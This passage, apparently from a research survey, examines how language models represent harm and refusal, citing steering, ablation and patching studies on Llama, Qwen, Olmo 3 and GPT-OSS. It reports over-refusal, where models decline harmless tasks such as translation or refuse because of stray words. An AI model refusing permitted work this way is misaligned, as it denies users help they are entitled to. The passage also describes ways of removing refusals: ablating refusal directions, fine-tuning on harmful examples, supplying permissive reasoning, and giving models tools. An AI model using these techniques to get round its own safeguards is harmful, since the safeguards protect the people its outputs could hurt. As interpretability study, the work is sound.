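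The null can also fail. In Qwen2.5 7B, one coordinate of the activation accounts for 59% of the variance at ordinary text positions. Nearly all matched random directions line up with that coordinate, and their cosines with one another reach 0.995, so no real relationship could stand out. Dividing each coordinate by its typical spread largely fixes this. One can also check the method on a relationship that is already known. Directions for moral content from different datasets should overlap, but at Olmo 3's last token before the reply they overlapped less than random directions did. A low overlap between refusal and moral content at that token therefore wouldn't show that the two are unrelated.

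### The size of the push

A large enough push in any direction will disturb a network, and that can look like a specific effect. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering Llama 3.1 8B along the harm direction, in a version of Zhao and colleagues' question task, flipped 23% of its answers. A later run compared the harm direction with 20 random directions of the same length, at two strengths. The harm direction flipped no answers and moved the model consistently towards judging requests safe. The random directions blurred the model's preference between the two answers and flipped many of the close cases, as many as 61% at the lower strength and 83% at the higher. For that model, the original result is therefore not evidence about harm. Reblitz-Richardson didn't repeat the test on a larger Qwen model, where steering had flipped 33% of answers.

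Random directions of equal length are now a common control. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, uses them for steering and ablation, after checking that each refusal direction works on ordinary harmful and harmless instructions. Equal length matters within a model, but the same strength can have very different effects in different models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the strength needed to induce refusal varies about tenfold between models, because their activations differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, a factor of 2,000, which is not extreme relative to the length of the activations, turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals.

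Researchers also have to look at what the model writes. Zhong and Li sort replies into refusals, real compliance and degenerate text, because gibberish is neither a refusal nor an attempt to help. When they steered Llama towards the compliant character, more than half of its replies were degenerate. If they had only counted missing refusals, they would have mistaken all of these for a change in the model's values.

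### Which representations researchers can find

Good controls don't help with representations that nobody has looked for. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models largely reuse representations from pre-training, including those for human and fictional characters. But they caution that reused representations may be systematically easier to interpret than ones the model learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused kind and overestimate how much reuse there is. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest.

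The bias would favour concept-read and character-held values over switches, because to find a direction for harm or sycophancy, a researcher needs a name for the property and examples of it, and pre-training text is full of both. A trigger that post-training built from features of its own examples may have no name. Some of the evidence for reuse comes from *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, which suggests that most features carry over. But such an autoencoder has no features for anything that post-training added, so new mechanisms would show up only in the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct.

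The worry is less serious for the refusal direction, because researchers can find it by sorting requests according to what the model does, without any theory of what the direction represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* used this method and found a direction with only a weak forerunner in the base model (their cosine is 0.155, compared with 0.070 at the 95th percentile of a matched null). Sorting by behaviour can therefore reveal a new mechanism at the point where it produces the refusal. It is harder to find what triggers the mechanism, because researchers again have to guess which properties of a request to test.

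## Are judging harm and refusing the same thing inside the model?

The belief that judging harm and refusing are the same thing inside the model grew out of the work that made refusal directions well known. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal while least disturbing the model's other behaviour. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer when this direction was removed, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too.

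The direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is the model's concept of harm. The models also refused the harmful requests, and the selection favoured whatever changed refusal most, so a refusal switch separate from any judgement of harm could have produced the same results. Zhao and colleagues cite several later papers that did treat the direction as the concept of harm, including one that interpreted removing it as making the model think a request was harmless. On that reading, the model would use a single representation for both judging harm and refusing, so changing one would always change the other.

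### Harm at the last word, refusal after it

Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The formatting markers after an instruction add no information about its content, but leaving them out reduced refusal of harmful instructions from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at the markers, although the unfamiliar format may also have weakened refusal.

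To find out what the activations represent at each position, they used harmless requests that the models refused and harmful requests that they accepted. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money". At each layer, the researchers took the average activation of refused harmful requests, μ_R, and that of accepted harmless requests, μ_A. They then scored other activations h by which average they resembled more:

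s(h) = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

In the earlier three-number example, the averages were (5, 2, 3) for harmful requests and (2, −2, 3) for harmless ones. Suppose the question about strangling options has the activation (2, −1, 3). Its cosines with the two averages are 0.74 and 0.97, so its score is about −0.24. The question groups with the harmless requests even though the model refuses it.

At the last token of the instruction, activations for harmless requests that the model went on to refuse fell mostly on the harmless side, and those for harmful requests that it went on to accept fell mostly on the harmful side. At the last formatting marker, both kinds of exception grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse or accept. The researchers also checked two earlier tokens and all the markers in between, but only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of exception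 by harm in all three models.

These are averages, and the evidence is less even for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues also used the score, averaged over layers, to classify requests as harmful or harmless:

| Model | Refused harmless requests classified as harmless | Accepted harmful requests classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen2 | 92% | 55% |

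The middle column contains many clear cases of refusal without a judgement of harm. The evidence in the last column is much weaker for the two newer models because, by this measure, over 40% of the harmful requests they accepted didn't register as harmful, which may be why they accepted them. Many of these requests came from Sorry-Bench, a collection that also covers milder matters such as unqualified professional advice, so some of the mismatch could be disagreement between the models and the people who labelled the requests.

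The last token of an instruction is also an awkward place to measure harm, because the activation there depends heavily on which token the instruction happens to end with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models from many training runs. In 71 of 75 runs, the identity of the last token helped explain how far prompts lay along the harmfulness direction. Other factors matter too, since pairs of models from the same training recipe still largely agreed on the ordering of prompts after a correction for the last token, with a mean correlation of 0.74.

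### Making harm and refusal give opposite answers

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them by adding the harmfulness direction, and up to 100% by adding the refusal direction. To separate the two effects, they used the inverted question described earlier, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if a prompt could cause harm and "No" if not.

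Given harmless instructions, Qwen2 normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of its answers to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Given harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", as if the instructions were harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The researchers report similar results for other wordings of the question and for Llama 3. This experiment is their best evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something about the request.

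However, the two interventions differed in more than the direction. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including formatting markers, because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. This could mean that the refusal direction does not carry the model's judgement of harm, since adding a direction that did should have changed the judgement. It could also mean that a direction taken from one token position does not work at another.

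The finding may also hold only for some models. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the question to each model because small models sometimes responded to the original instruction instead. In a controlled test on Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers, so *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* treats the causal claim as supported only by the Qwen results.

### Kinds of harm

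If the model used one representation for both harm and refusal, that representation should vary in the same way across kinds of harmful request. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a set of labelled harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. The researchers conclude that the model distinguishes kinds of harm but refuses them all in much the same way.

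The two cosines come from different token positions, and directions at the last marker may look alike partly because activations there vary in so few dimensions. The steering results don't have this problem. For instructions in the hate, harassment and violence category, the researchers subtracted various harmfulness directions and measured how often Qwen2 then denied that the instructions could cause harm. It did so every time with the direction from the same category, 52% of the time with the average direction over all categories, and 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning. The direction for adult content worked as well as the matching one, which suggests that the model's categories don't follow the labels exactly.

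The researchers also built a harm detector from these activations, and its performance likewise depended on category. With Qwen2 and general examples of harmful requests, it detected 22% of the sexual content in a separate test set. Adding examples of sexual content raised this to 94%. "The harmfulness direction" is therefore an average over several related concepts, and its exact orientation depends on which harmful requests a researcher includes.

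Training can also change a model's disposition to refuse without much changing its concept of harm, as far as the harm score measures that concept. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples that taught them to accept harmful requests. The models began accepting harmful requests that weren't among these examples, but the harm score at the end of the instruction hardly moved.

The training changed the models' internal representation of refusal less than their behaviour suggests. At the last formatting marker, the harmful requests that the models now accepted still differed from ordinary harmless ones along a particular direction. Adding that direction to other requests caused refusal, with only a slightly weaker effect than before the training. The training seems to have changed how the models responded to their harm and refusal signals, or how strong those signals had to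 be, more than it changed either representation. The models also received only small amounts of narrow training, and heavier training might have changed their judgement of harm as well.

### Refusal has more than one direction

So far the comparison has treated refusal as a single line in activation space. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are *cones*, built from a few mutually perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on:

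v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … , with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The condition on λ lets us mix the basic directions in any proportion but not subtract any of them. For example, if b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), then (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies inside the cone, but (−0.6, 0.8, 0) lies outside it because it subtracts b₁. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each trained cone and tested their effect on refusal. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

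Zhao and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, and infer that the two directions elicit refusal in different ways. But two directions inside the same refusal cone can be exactly perpendicular and both cause refusal, so cosines and refusal counts alone can't rule out that the harmfulness direction is another refusal direction. The evidence for calling it a harmfulness direction comes from harmful requests the model accepts, harmless requests it refuses, and the inverted question.

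To compare reasons for refusing, Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, some harmful and some that models decline for the non-moral reasons described earlier. In Gemma 2 9B, cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or content policy grouped together, apart from refusals due to missing information or ability. These lower values needn't conflict with the 0.89 from Zhao and colleagues, whose categories all concerned harmful requests.

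Joad and colleagues found that steering along different directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. As they increased the strength along any of the directions, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The wording varied by direction. Some directions produced refusals that cited a policy, others produced requests for missing context, and others produced softer deflections. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to one style or subject.

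Removing directions revealed a difference between kinds of refusal that adding them had not. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and nearly all the harmless ones that they had refused by mistake. They still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human, so these refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

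Joad and colleagues took their measurements at the token just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues place refusal. If that position held only a decision to refuse, the direction should be the same whatever the reason for refusing. The directions vary, which suggests that the position also holds some information about the reason, and that the separation between the last word and the markers is a matter of degree. Zhao and colleagues call their paper an existence proof that harmfulness is separable from refusal, but say that the two could be interleaved.

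### Nearly perpendicular in one study, nearly parallel in another

Later measurements of the angle between harm and refusal disagree widely. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from the prompt and compared it with the change in activations that accompanies refusal at the point where the model gives its verdict. The absolute cosine between the two was at most 0.10 at every layer. For individual languages at layer 11, the cosine ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil.

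At that layer, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same, with pairwise cosines of about 0.90. The model nevertheless refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages, so Kompella and Mahajan argue that the gap in refusals arises after the model has detected the harm. But they also found that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was about one and a half times as large in English as in the other languages, so a weaker harm signal could account for some of the gap.

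*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports nearly the opposite geometry in eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The cosine between the harm and refusal directions was 0.76 to 0.97 "of ceiling", so a request's position along one direction nearly determines its position along the other. The ceiling reflects how closely two estimates of the same direction agree when each uses a separate half of the data. If two such estimates had a cosine of 0.90, a measured cosine of 0.81 between harm and refusal would be 0.90 of ceiling.

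Yet the studies didn't measure the same pair of directions, as the following comparison, which includes *HARC*, shows.

| Study | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful minus harmless, last token of the instruction | Refused minus accepted, last formatting marker | About 0.1 in Llama 2 |
| *HARC* | Harmful minus harmless, last token of the instruction | Harmful minus harmless, after the instruction | Highest near layer 12 and low in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B |
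| Kompella and Mahajan | Harmful minus benign, in the prompt | Refused minus answered, at the verdict | At most 0.10 |
| *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | Harmful minus benign, last position before the reply | Refused minus answered among harmful requests, same position | 0.76–0.97 of ceiling |

Token position probably explains much of the disagreement. The three studies with low cosines take the harm direction from the prompt and the refusal direction from a later position, while the tool-use study takes both from the last position before the reply. Subtracting benign from harmful activations at that position is essentially how Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction. If Zhao and colleagues are right that activations there group mainly by what the model is about to do, the tool-use study compared two estimates of a refusal direction, which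 should be close.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity between the harm and refusal directions can depend heavily on the positions they are taken from. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports the cosine of 0.977 mentioned earlier when both directions come from the end of the instruction, but only 0.16 when it compares harm at the instruction with a refusal direction from further downstream.

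Reading the harm and refusal directions at different tokens could lower the cosine between them even if the model represented only one thing, since activations differ in many ways between positions. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a change of position doesn't always separate two directions for the same concept. *HARC* also computes both directions from the text of the model's replies. In layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply are still aligned, as are the two refusal directions, while harm and refusal are nearly perpendicular.

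The result also depends on the layer. At layer 12 of the same model, all four of these directions lie close to a single line, so a researcher who looked only there would conclude that harm and refusal were the same thing. But the choice of layer can't explain the high cosines in the tool-use study, which took its directions from the deepest layer it examined in each model. If those models resembled Llama 3.1 8B in *HARC*, late layers should have given a low cosine.

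The last factor is the choice of prompts. The tool-use study computed its refusal direction by comparing harmful tasks that a model refused with harmful tasks that it carried out. If a model tends to refuse the tasks that it represents as most harmful, the refused tasks will also lie further along the harm direction on average. The two directions will then be similar even if the model represents harm and refusal separately. Finding out which factor matters most would require a single set of prompts covering all four combinations of harm and refusal, with measurements at both positions and at every layer of one model.

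Representing harm and refusing are not equivalent, even when their directions are highly aligned. All eight models refused less often when they had tools and an instruction to use them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 94% of the harmful tasks in ordinary conversation and 10% with tools, though its activations still contained information about harm. Among the third of tasks that models represented as least harmful, refusal rates in conversation and with tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The same reading for harm could therefore be followed by a refusal or not. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some separation between harm and refusal remains.

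### Separate representations can still be connected

The mismatched cases, the inverted question and the training results make it unlikely that judging harm and refusing are the same thing in these models. The cosines are weaker evidence because they depend so much on how researchers obtain them. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, also found that the similarity of refusal directions from different languages only partly predicted whether one could substitute for another.

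Refusal may still depend on judging harm. Steering towards harm produced refusals in all three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, although it worked much less well in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than steering towards refusal. They suggest that the harm signal influences whether these models refuse, but is not always enough to cause a refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan show how the harm direction can affect refusal even though its cosine with the refusal direction is near zero. When they added the harm direction once, at layer 10, the model's intermediate estimate of the probability of a refusal word rose about fivefold at that layer, but the increase had disappeared by the final layer. When they added the direction at every step as the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals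 in about 13% of cases. In a separate comparison of layers, the effect was strong from layer 5 to layer 10 and had dropped sharply by layer 14, so whether the model would refuse may have been mostly determined by then.

The direction Kompella and Mahajan computed from the refusals themselves produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts. It tracks refusal without reliably causing it, so its low cosine similarity with the harm direction shows only that the late trace of a refusal differs from the earlier representation of harm. The samples were small, and they tested the step-by-step effect only in this reasoning model.

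Finding separate representations of harm and refusal rules out the earlier interpretation that the refusal direction is the model's concept of harm. The finding is still consistent with refusal depending on that concept, because a model that first judges whether a request is harmful and then decides how to respond would also need two representations. It is equally consistent with a refusal mechanism that works without the concept of harm. Which of these a model has depends on what information it normally uses to decide whether to refuse.

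## What does the decision to refuse read?

A decision *reads* a piece of information if changing only that information would change the decision. The would-be poisoner's request contains several things that the decision to refuse could read: somebody would be hurt, the plan is a betrayal, and the request may include the word "poison". A model might recognise all of these but use only one when it refuses.

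The most direct test is *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a September 2026 preprint by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, who also wrote the note on measurement errors. It compares what refusal reads with what moral judgement reads in the same model, mostly using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

### Moral concepts are older than refusal

Reblitz-Richardson first looked for the model's moral knowledge, using three collections of texts with and without moral content. In one pair of texts, a woman returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, while in the other a woman counts her change before leaving the shop. For each collection, the difference between the model's mean activations on moral and neutral texts gave a direction. The three directions differ from one another, and together they span a three-dimensional *subspace* of the model's 4,096-dimensional activation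 space. This subspace contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of the three directions.

Olmo 3's published intermediate versions show when this moral subspace formed. After 1,000 steps of pre-training, its cosine with the final pre-trained version was already 0.869, and by the end it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's version, and later stages of post-training left it there. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a rotation that preserved the model's moral knowledge. A simple classifier supports this interpretation, since it could tell moral from neutral texts with 100% accuracy at every stage. But that includes the earliest stage, when the subspace was still forming, so this test would probably miss a moderate loss of knowledge.

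In the base model, by contrast, the refusal direction has only the weak forerunner mentioned earlier, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.155. Over 13 saved versions from late pre-training, the forerunner settled into its final form but did not move closer to the later refusal direction. Most of the refusal mechanism therefore seems to come from post-training.

Refusal changed far more than the moral subspace during fine-tuning, but the contrast is less stark than the figures Reblitz-Richardson sets side by side, 0.999 and 0.155, suggest. The 0.999 describes the moral subspace before fine-tuning, while the 0.155 compares refusal before and after it. The same before-and-after comparison gives 0.757 for the moral subspace. The refusal directions also come from a formatting marker just before the reply, and a base model has had little reason to learn what that marker means.

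A mechanism that post-training built can still take an older concept as its input, so this history doesn't settle what refusal reads.

### Copying the moral subspace piece by piece

To find out, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching on 42 pairs of matched requests, such as the earlier pair about embezzling an employer's funds or handling them honestly. Each patch copied only the part of the difference that lay along the first k of 16 moral directions, with k set to 1, 3, 8 and 16:

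a′ = a + Pₖ(b − a)

Here a and b are the activations for the two requests, and Pₖ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of the first k directions. In the earlier example, a = (6, 3, 3) and b = (−1, 2, 5), so b − a = (−7, −1, 2). If the first two moral directions were the first two coordinate axes, P₂ would keep (−7, −1, 0), and the patched activation would be (−1, 2, 3).

Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much each patch changed two readings at the marker before the reply, one along the refusal direction and one along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. The *transfer* is the fraction of the full patch's effect that the partial patch reproduces.

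| Moral directions copied | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Patching in more directions from the moral subspace kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Patching in the harm direction alone produced a transfer to refusal of 0.33, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Random directions had almost no effect.

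Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harm and very little else that the model has learned about morality. If that is right, the model's judgment of embezzlement might depend on dishonesty and broken trust as well as harm, but its refusal to help with it would depend almost entirely on the harm.

### How firm is the result for Olmo 3?

The harm direction accounts for only about a third of the full patch's effect on refusal, so most of what makes Olmo 3 treat the two requests in a pair differently lies outside both that direction and the moral subspace. Some of it may still be information about harm, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ by category, and a single average direction would miss part of that variation. Some of it may be wording, since requests that contain "embezzle" and "honestly" differ in their words as well as their intent.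 The evidence that refusal depends more on harm than on other moral content is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depends on harm alone.

The parts of the network that produce the refusal signal give the same impression. Attention in each layer is split among many units called heads. In Olmo 3, the most important head accounts for about 12% of the heads' specific contribution to refusal, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten clearly carries moral content or information about harm. If there is a pathway from harm to refusal, it is spread across many heads that each contribute a little.

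The number of pairs is also too small for the main comparison. When the patch covered the original three-direction moral subspace, transfer to judgement exceeded transfer to refusal by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to determine whether there is one. There is no interval for the larger gap at 16 directions. Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the plateau, because the interval for refusal at that point ends at 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgement. The plateau appeared again in 19 new pairs, at 0.20 compared with 0.27 in the original 23. But the new pairs retested only refusal, since the judgement figures come from a set of pairs common to all the runs.

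The size of the gap also depends on the layer. The main experiment used layer 16. At layer 12, transfer to refusal was 0.43 and transfer to judgement was 0.53, a difference equal to the 0.10 tolerance that Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance for treating two transfers as equal. This makes it less certain that refusal reads only harm in the model as a whole, though it doesn't contradict the finding at layer 16, because the model may combine information differently closer to the reply.

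All of these figures are measurements inside the network, and a change in the refusal reading need not change the reply. Olmo 3 rarely refuses requests of this kind. When requests were graded by how harmful their intent was, it refused only about 17% of those in the most harmful grade. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this weak response to intent as a sign that refusal depends on a surface impression of harm. That is plausible, but a model with a high threshold for refusing would behave the same way.

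In a separate experiment that did count refusals, removing the direction for moral judgement at one layer raised Olmo 3's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 62 to 74. The number stayed at 62 when five random directions were used instead. Moral judgement and refusal are therefore not completely independent in this model. Some moral content may normally make the model more willing to answer, or the removal may have disturbed something close to the refusal mechanism, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

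### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same kind of patching gave a different result in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Moral directions to refusal | Harm direction to refusal | Moral directions to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | about 0.66 |

In Llama, copying the moral directions reproduced most of the effect on refusal, about as much as for judgement. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced clearly less, so refusal in this model seems to read a broad range of moral content.

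Llama's moral directions seem to be more than a richer description of harm. Reblitz-Richardson built four harm directions from requests of graded severity and measured how much they overlapped with the moral directions that drive refusal. The harm directions covered about 21% of the moral directions, no more than four directions built the same way from positive and negative sentiment, which covered about 24%.

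A second experiment on Llama fits the broad reading. Removing its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on 48 moral judgement questions from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions of the same size left accuracy near 75%. In Olmo 3 and Qwen, removing the refusal direction changed moral judgement no more than removing random directions did. Refusal and moral judgement seem to share more mechanisms in Llama than in the other two models.

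The comparison between Llama and Olmo 3 depends partly on the choice of layer. Llama's figures come from layer 12 because its refusal was already determined by layer 16, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that any layer from 8 to 14 would have been defensible. Olmo 3's transfer to refusal was also higher at layer 12, as noted above. The models still differ at that layer (0.85 against 0.43), but by less than the table suggests.

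Qwen falls in between. Its refusal reads more than the single harm direction, but the gap between refusal and judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, based on only 19 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson classifies the result as indeterminate.

The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is correlational. In the model's written reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction but only 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. This suggests that refusal is more closely related to harm than to other moral content, but nobody has patched the moral subspace in this model to see what changes. One obstacle is that removing any single direction had little effect on the model's refusals unless it also made the text incoherent.

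These models differ in developer, size, training data and method, so comparing them can't explain why one reads more than another. The study is also by one researcher, and no outside group has replicated the preprint. However, Reblitz-Richardson published the hypotheses and decision rules before running the main tests, and reported results that didn't meet them.

### A refusal that reasoning can reverse

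GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it replies, so Reblitz-Richardson could run a test in ordinary language by supplying the start of that reasoning and letting the model continue. Given reasoning that a harmless request would help to cause harm, the model refused all 7 harmless requests. Given reasoning that a harmful request was legitimate, it answered 6 of 10 requests that it would otherwise have refused, and 5 of the same 10 in a repeat.

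If a value works through the model's concepts, giving the model a new account of what a request amounts to should change whether it refuses, even when the user's words stay the same. A refusal triggered only by those words would occur under either account.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the model follows a decision already stated in the argument. The example argument against a harmless request ends "so the safe action is to decline", and a model that continues such a passage may refuse without having changed its view of the harm. Testing arguments that describe the harm but give no verdict would distinguish the two explanations. Measurements inside the model don't distinguish them. The reading along the refusal direction did move towards answering as the arguments for a harmful request got stronger, but readings along about one in five random directions moved as far.

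The samples are also tiny. Even 7 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate of 65%. The test shows that reasoning can reverse a refusal in this model, but not how often the model's own reasoning does so, because a researcher wrote the arguments.

### Working backwards from the refusal direction

Patching tests concepts that a researcher has already chosen. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, began at the other end and searched for whatever would raise the refusal signal. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and used its reading along the refusal direction at layer 15 as a refusal score, R. They then calculated the *gradient* of R at layer 5, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations there would raise the score fastest. Finally, they compared the gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder:

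RGᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and ∇R is the gradient. A large positive value means that adding a little of the feature early in the network would strengthen refusal later.

They tried this on three harmless requests: a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test the effect of a new bacterium in the laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three. For the hug, the features with the highest values concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those with the most negative values included features for social gestures, greetings and farewells. For the payment, the top features included ones for scams, concealment and fakes.

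Adding each of these features made the model refuse in a way that matched the feature. Lee and colleagues report that with the scam feature added, the model said it would not explain how to scam people. When they added the refusal direction itself, the model also refused, but it wrote that asking for money in exchange for a service is a legitimate business practice, then warned about fraud anyway. The scam feature seems to have made the model refuse by changing what it took the request to be, while the refusal direction made it refuse without a clear change of that kind. The earlier yoga example was consistent with both explanations, and these results partly distinguish them.

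A commenter on the post pointed out that models often give plausible reasons for refusals that had other causes, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence on its own. The calculation of what raises the refusal score is stronger evidence. But the researchers wrote the three prompts to fall near the border between answering and refusing, and one of them called the prompts "very cherry-picked" in the discussion. He didn't expect the method to find features that make much sense for prompts further from the border. The choice of layer 5 was arbitrary. The researchers also added each feature at roughly the highest strength it reaches in any text, and a request for a hug would hardly activate the "sexual violence" feature that strongly on its own. The experiment therefore shows that refusal in this model can depend on specific concepts of harm, but not how much it depends on them for typical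 requests.

In a broader study, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used features of this kind to intervene on refusal in two open chat models and confirmed the features' effects on several collections of harmful requests.

### Stray words and leftover phrasing

Refusal seems to depend on more than the harm in a request, because a word with no role in the request can also affect it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated harm word to the end of 130 prompts that eight open models had all answered. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

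This looks like refusal operating separately from the models' concept of harm, but the models may also have misunderstood the requests. In one test on Qwen3.5 4B, Zhang and colleagues added the words that were most effective at triggering refusals to harmless prompts. In nearly 99% of the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. If a model takes a question about storing flour that ends in "bomb" to be partly about bombs, it will refuse even if its refusals depend on its concept of harm.

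In their main test on harmful prompts, the researchers kept only cases in which the model, asked in a fresh chat, confidently named the word that didn't belong. Even in these cases, the model refused more often when the word was present. Its refusals didn't make proper use of its ability to spot the misplaced word, so the decision to refuse can rest on a cruder estimate of harm than the model could produce if asked.

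Safety training may be part of the reason. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what remains of a harmful training example when the explicitly harmful words are removed. For example, "Tell me how to poison his coffee without anyone noticing" still contains a request for a method and a wish for secrecy after "poison" is removed, and a model could learn to associate refusal with either. In the models' activations, harmless requests that they refused were closer to these remnants than harmless requests that they answered were. The form of the replies in safety training may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they don't contain a refusal.

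### Mistaken refusals depend on the task

A model may also refuse a harmless task because of the text it has to work on. For example, it may refuse to classify the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?", even though the task requires no advice on killing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied these refusals, first in Llama 3.1 8B and then in two other small models, and compared them with refusals of requests that were themselves harmful.

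Llama's mistaken refusals varied greatly with the task. The model wrongly refused 37% of harmless requests for translation and 28% of those for sentiment analysis, but under 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle the words of a sentence. The embedded texts came from the same kinds of sources, and the model could refuse a text in one task and process it in another. Whatever triggers these refusals must therefore combine the words with the task, since alarming words alone would not produce this pattern, but it doesn't combine them well enough to distinguish translating a sentence from acting on it.

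Maskey and colleagues found a similar pattern in the activations. At the middle layers, requests grouped mainly by task, and the harmless requests that Llama refused stayed within their task's group instead of joining the refused harmful requests. The researchers then computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single best direction could capture:

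| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The refusal direction for harmful requests was much the same across tasks in all three models. This could be because these refusals share an input such as harm, or because they share only the final step of refusing. Mistaken refusals had no common direction in Llama. In Qwen and Gemma, the two kinds of refusal differed by only four to six percentage points, so the evidence that they have different structures comes mostly from Llama.

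Some of the separation may also come from the prompts. Harmful instructions and harmless tasks with sensitive content use different words and come from different datasets. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of refusal as early as the first layer, before the network had done much processing. The researchers acknowledge that its success at that layer may reflect surface differences.

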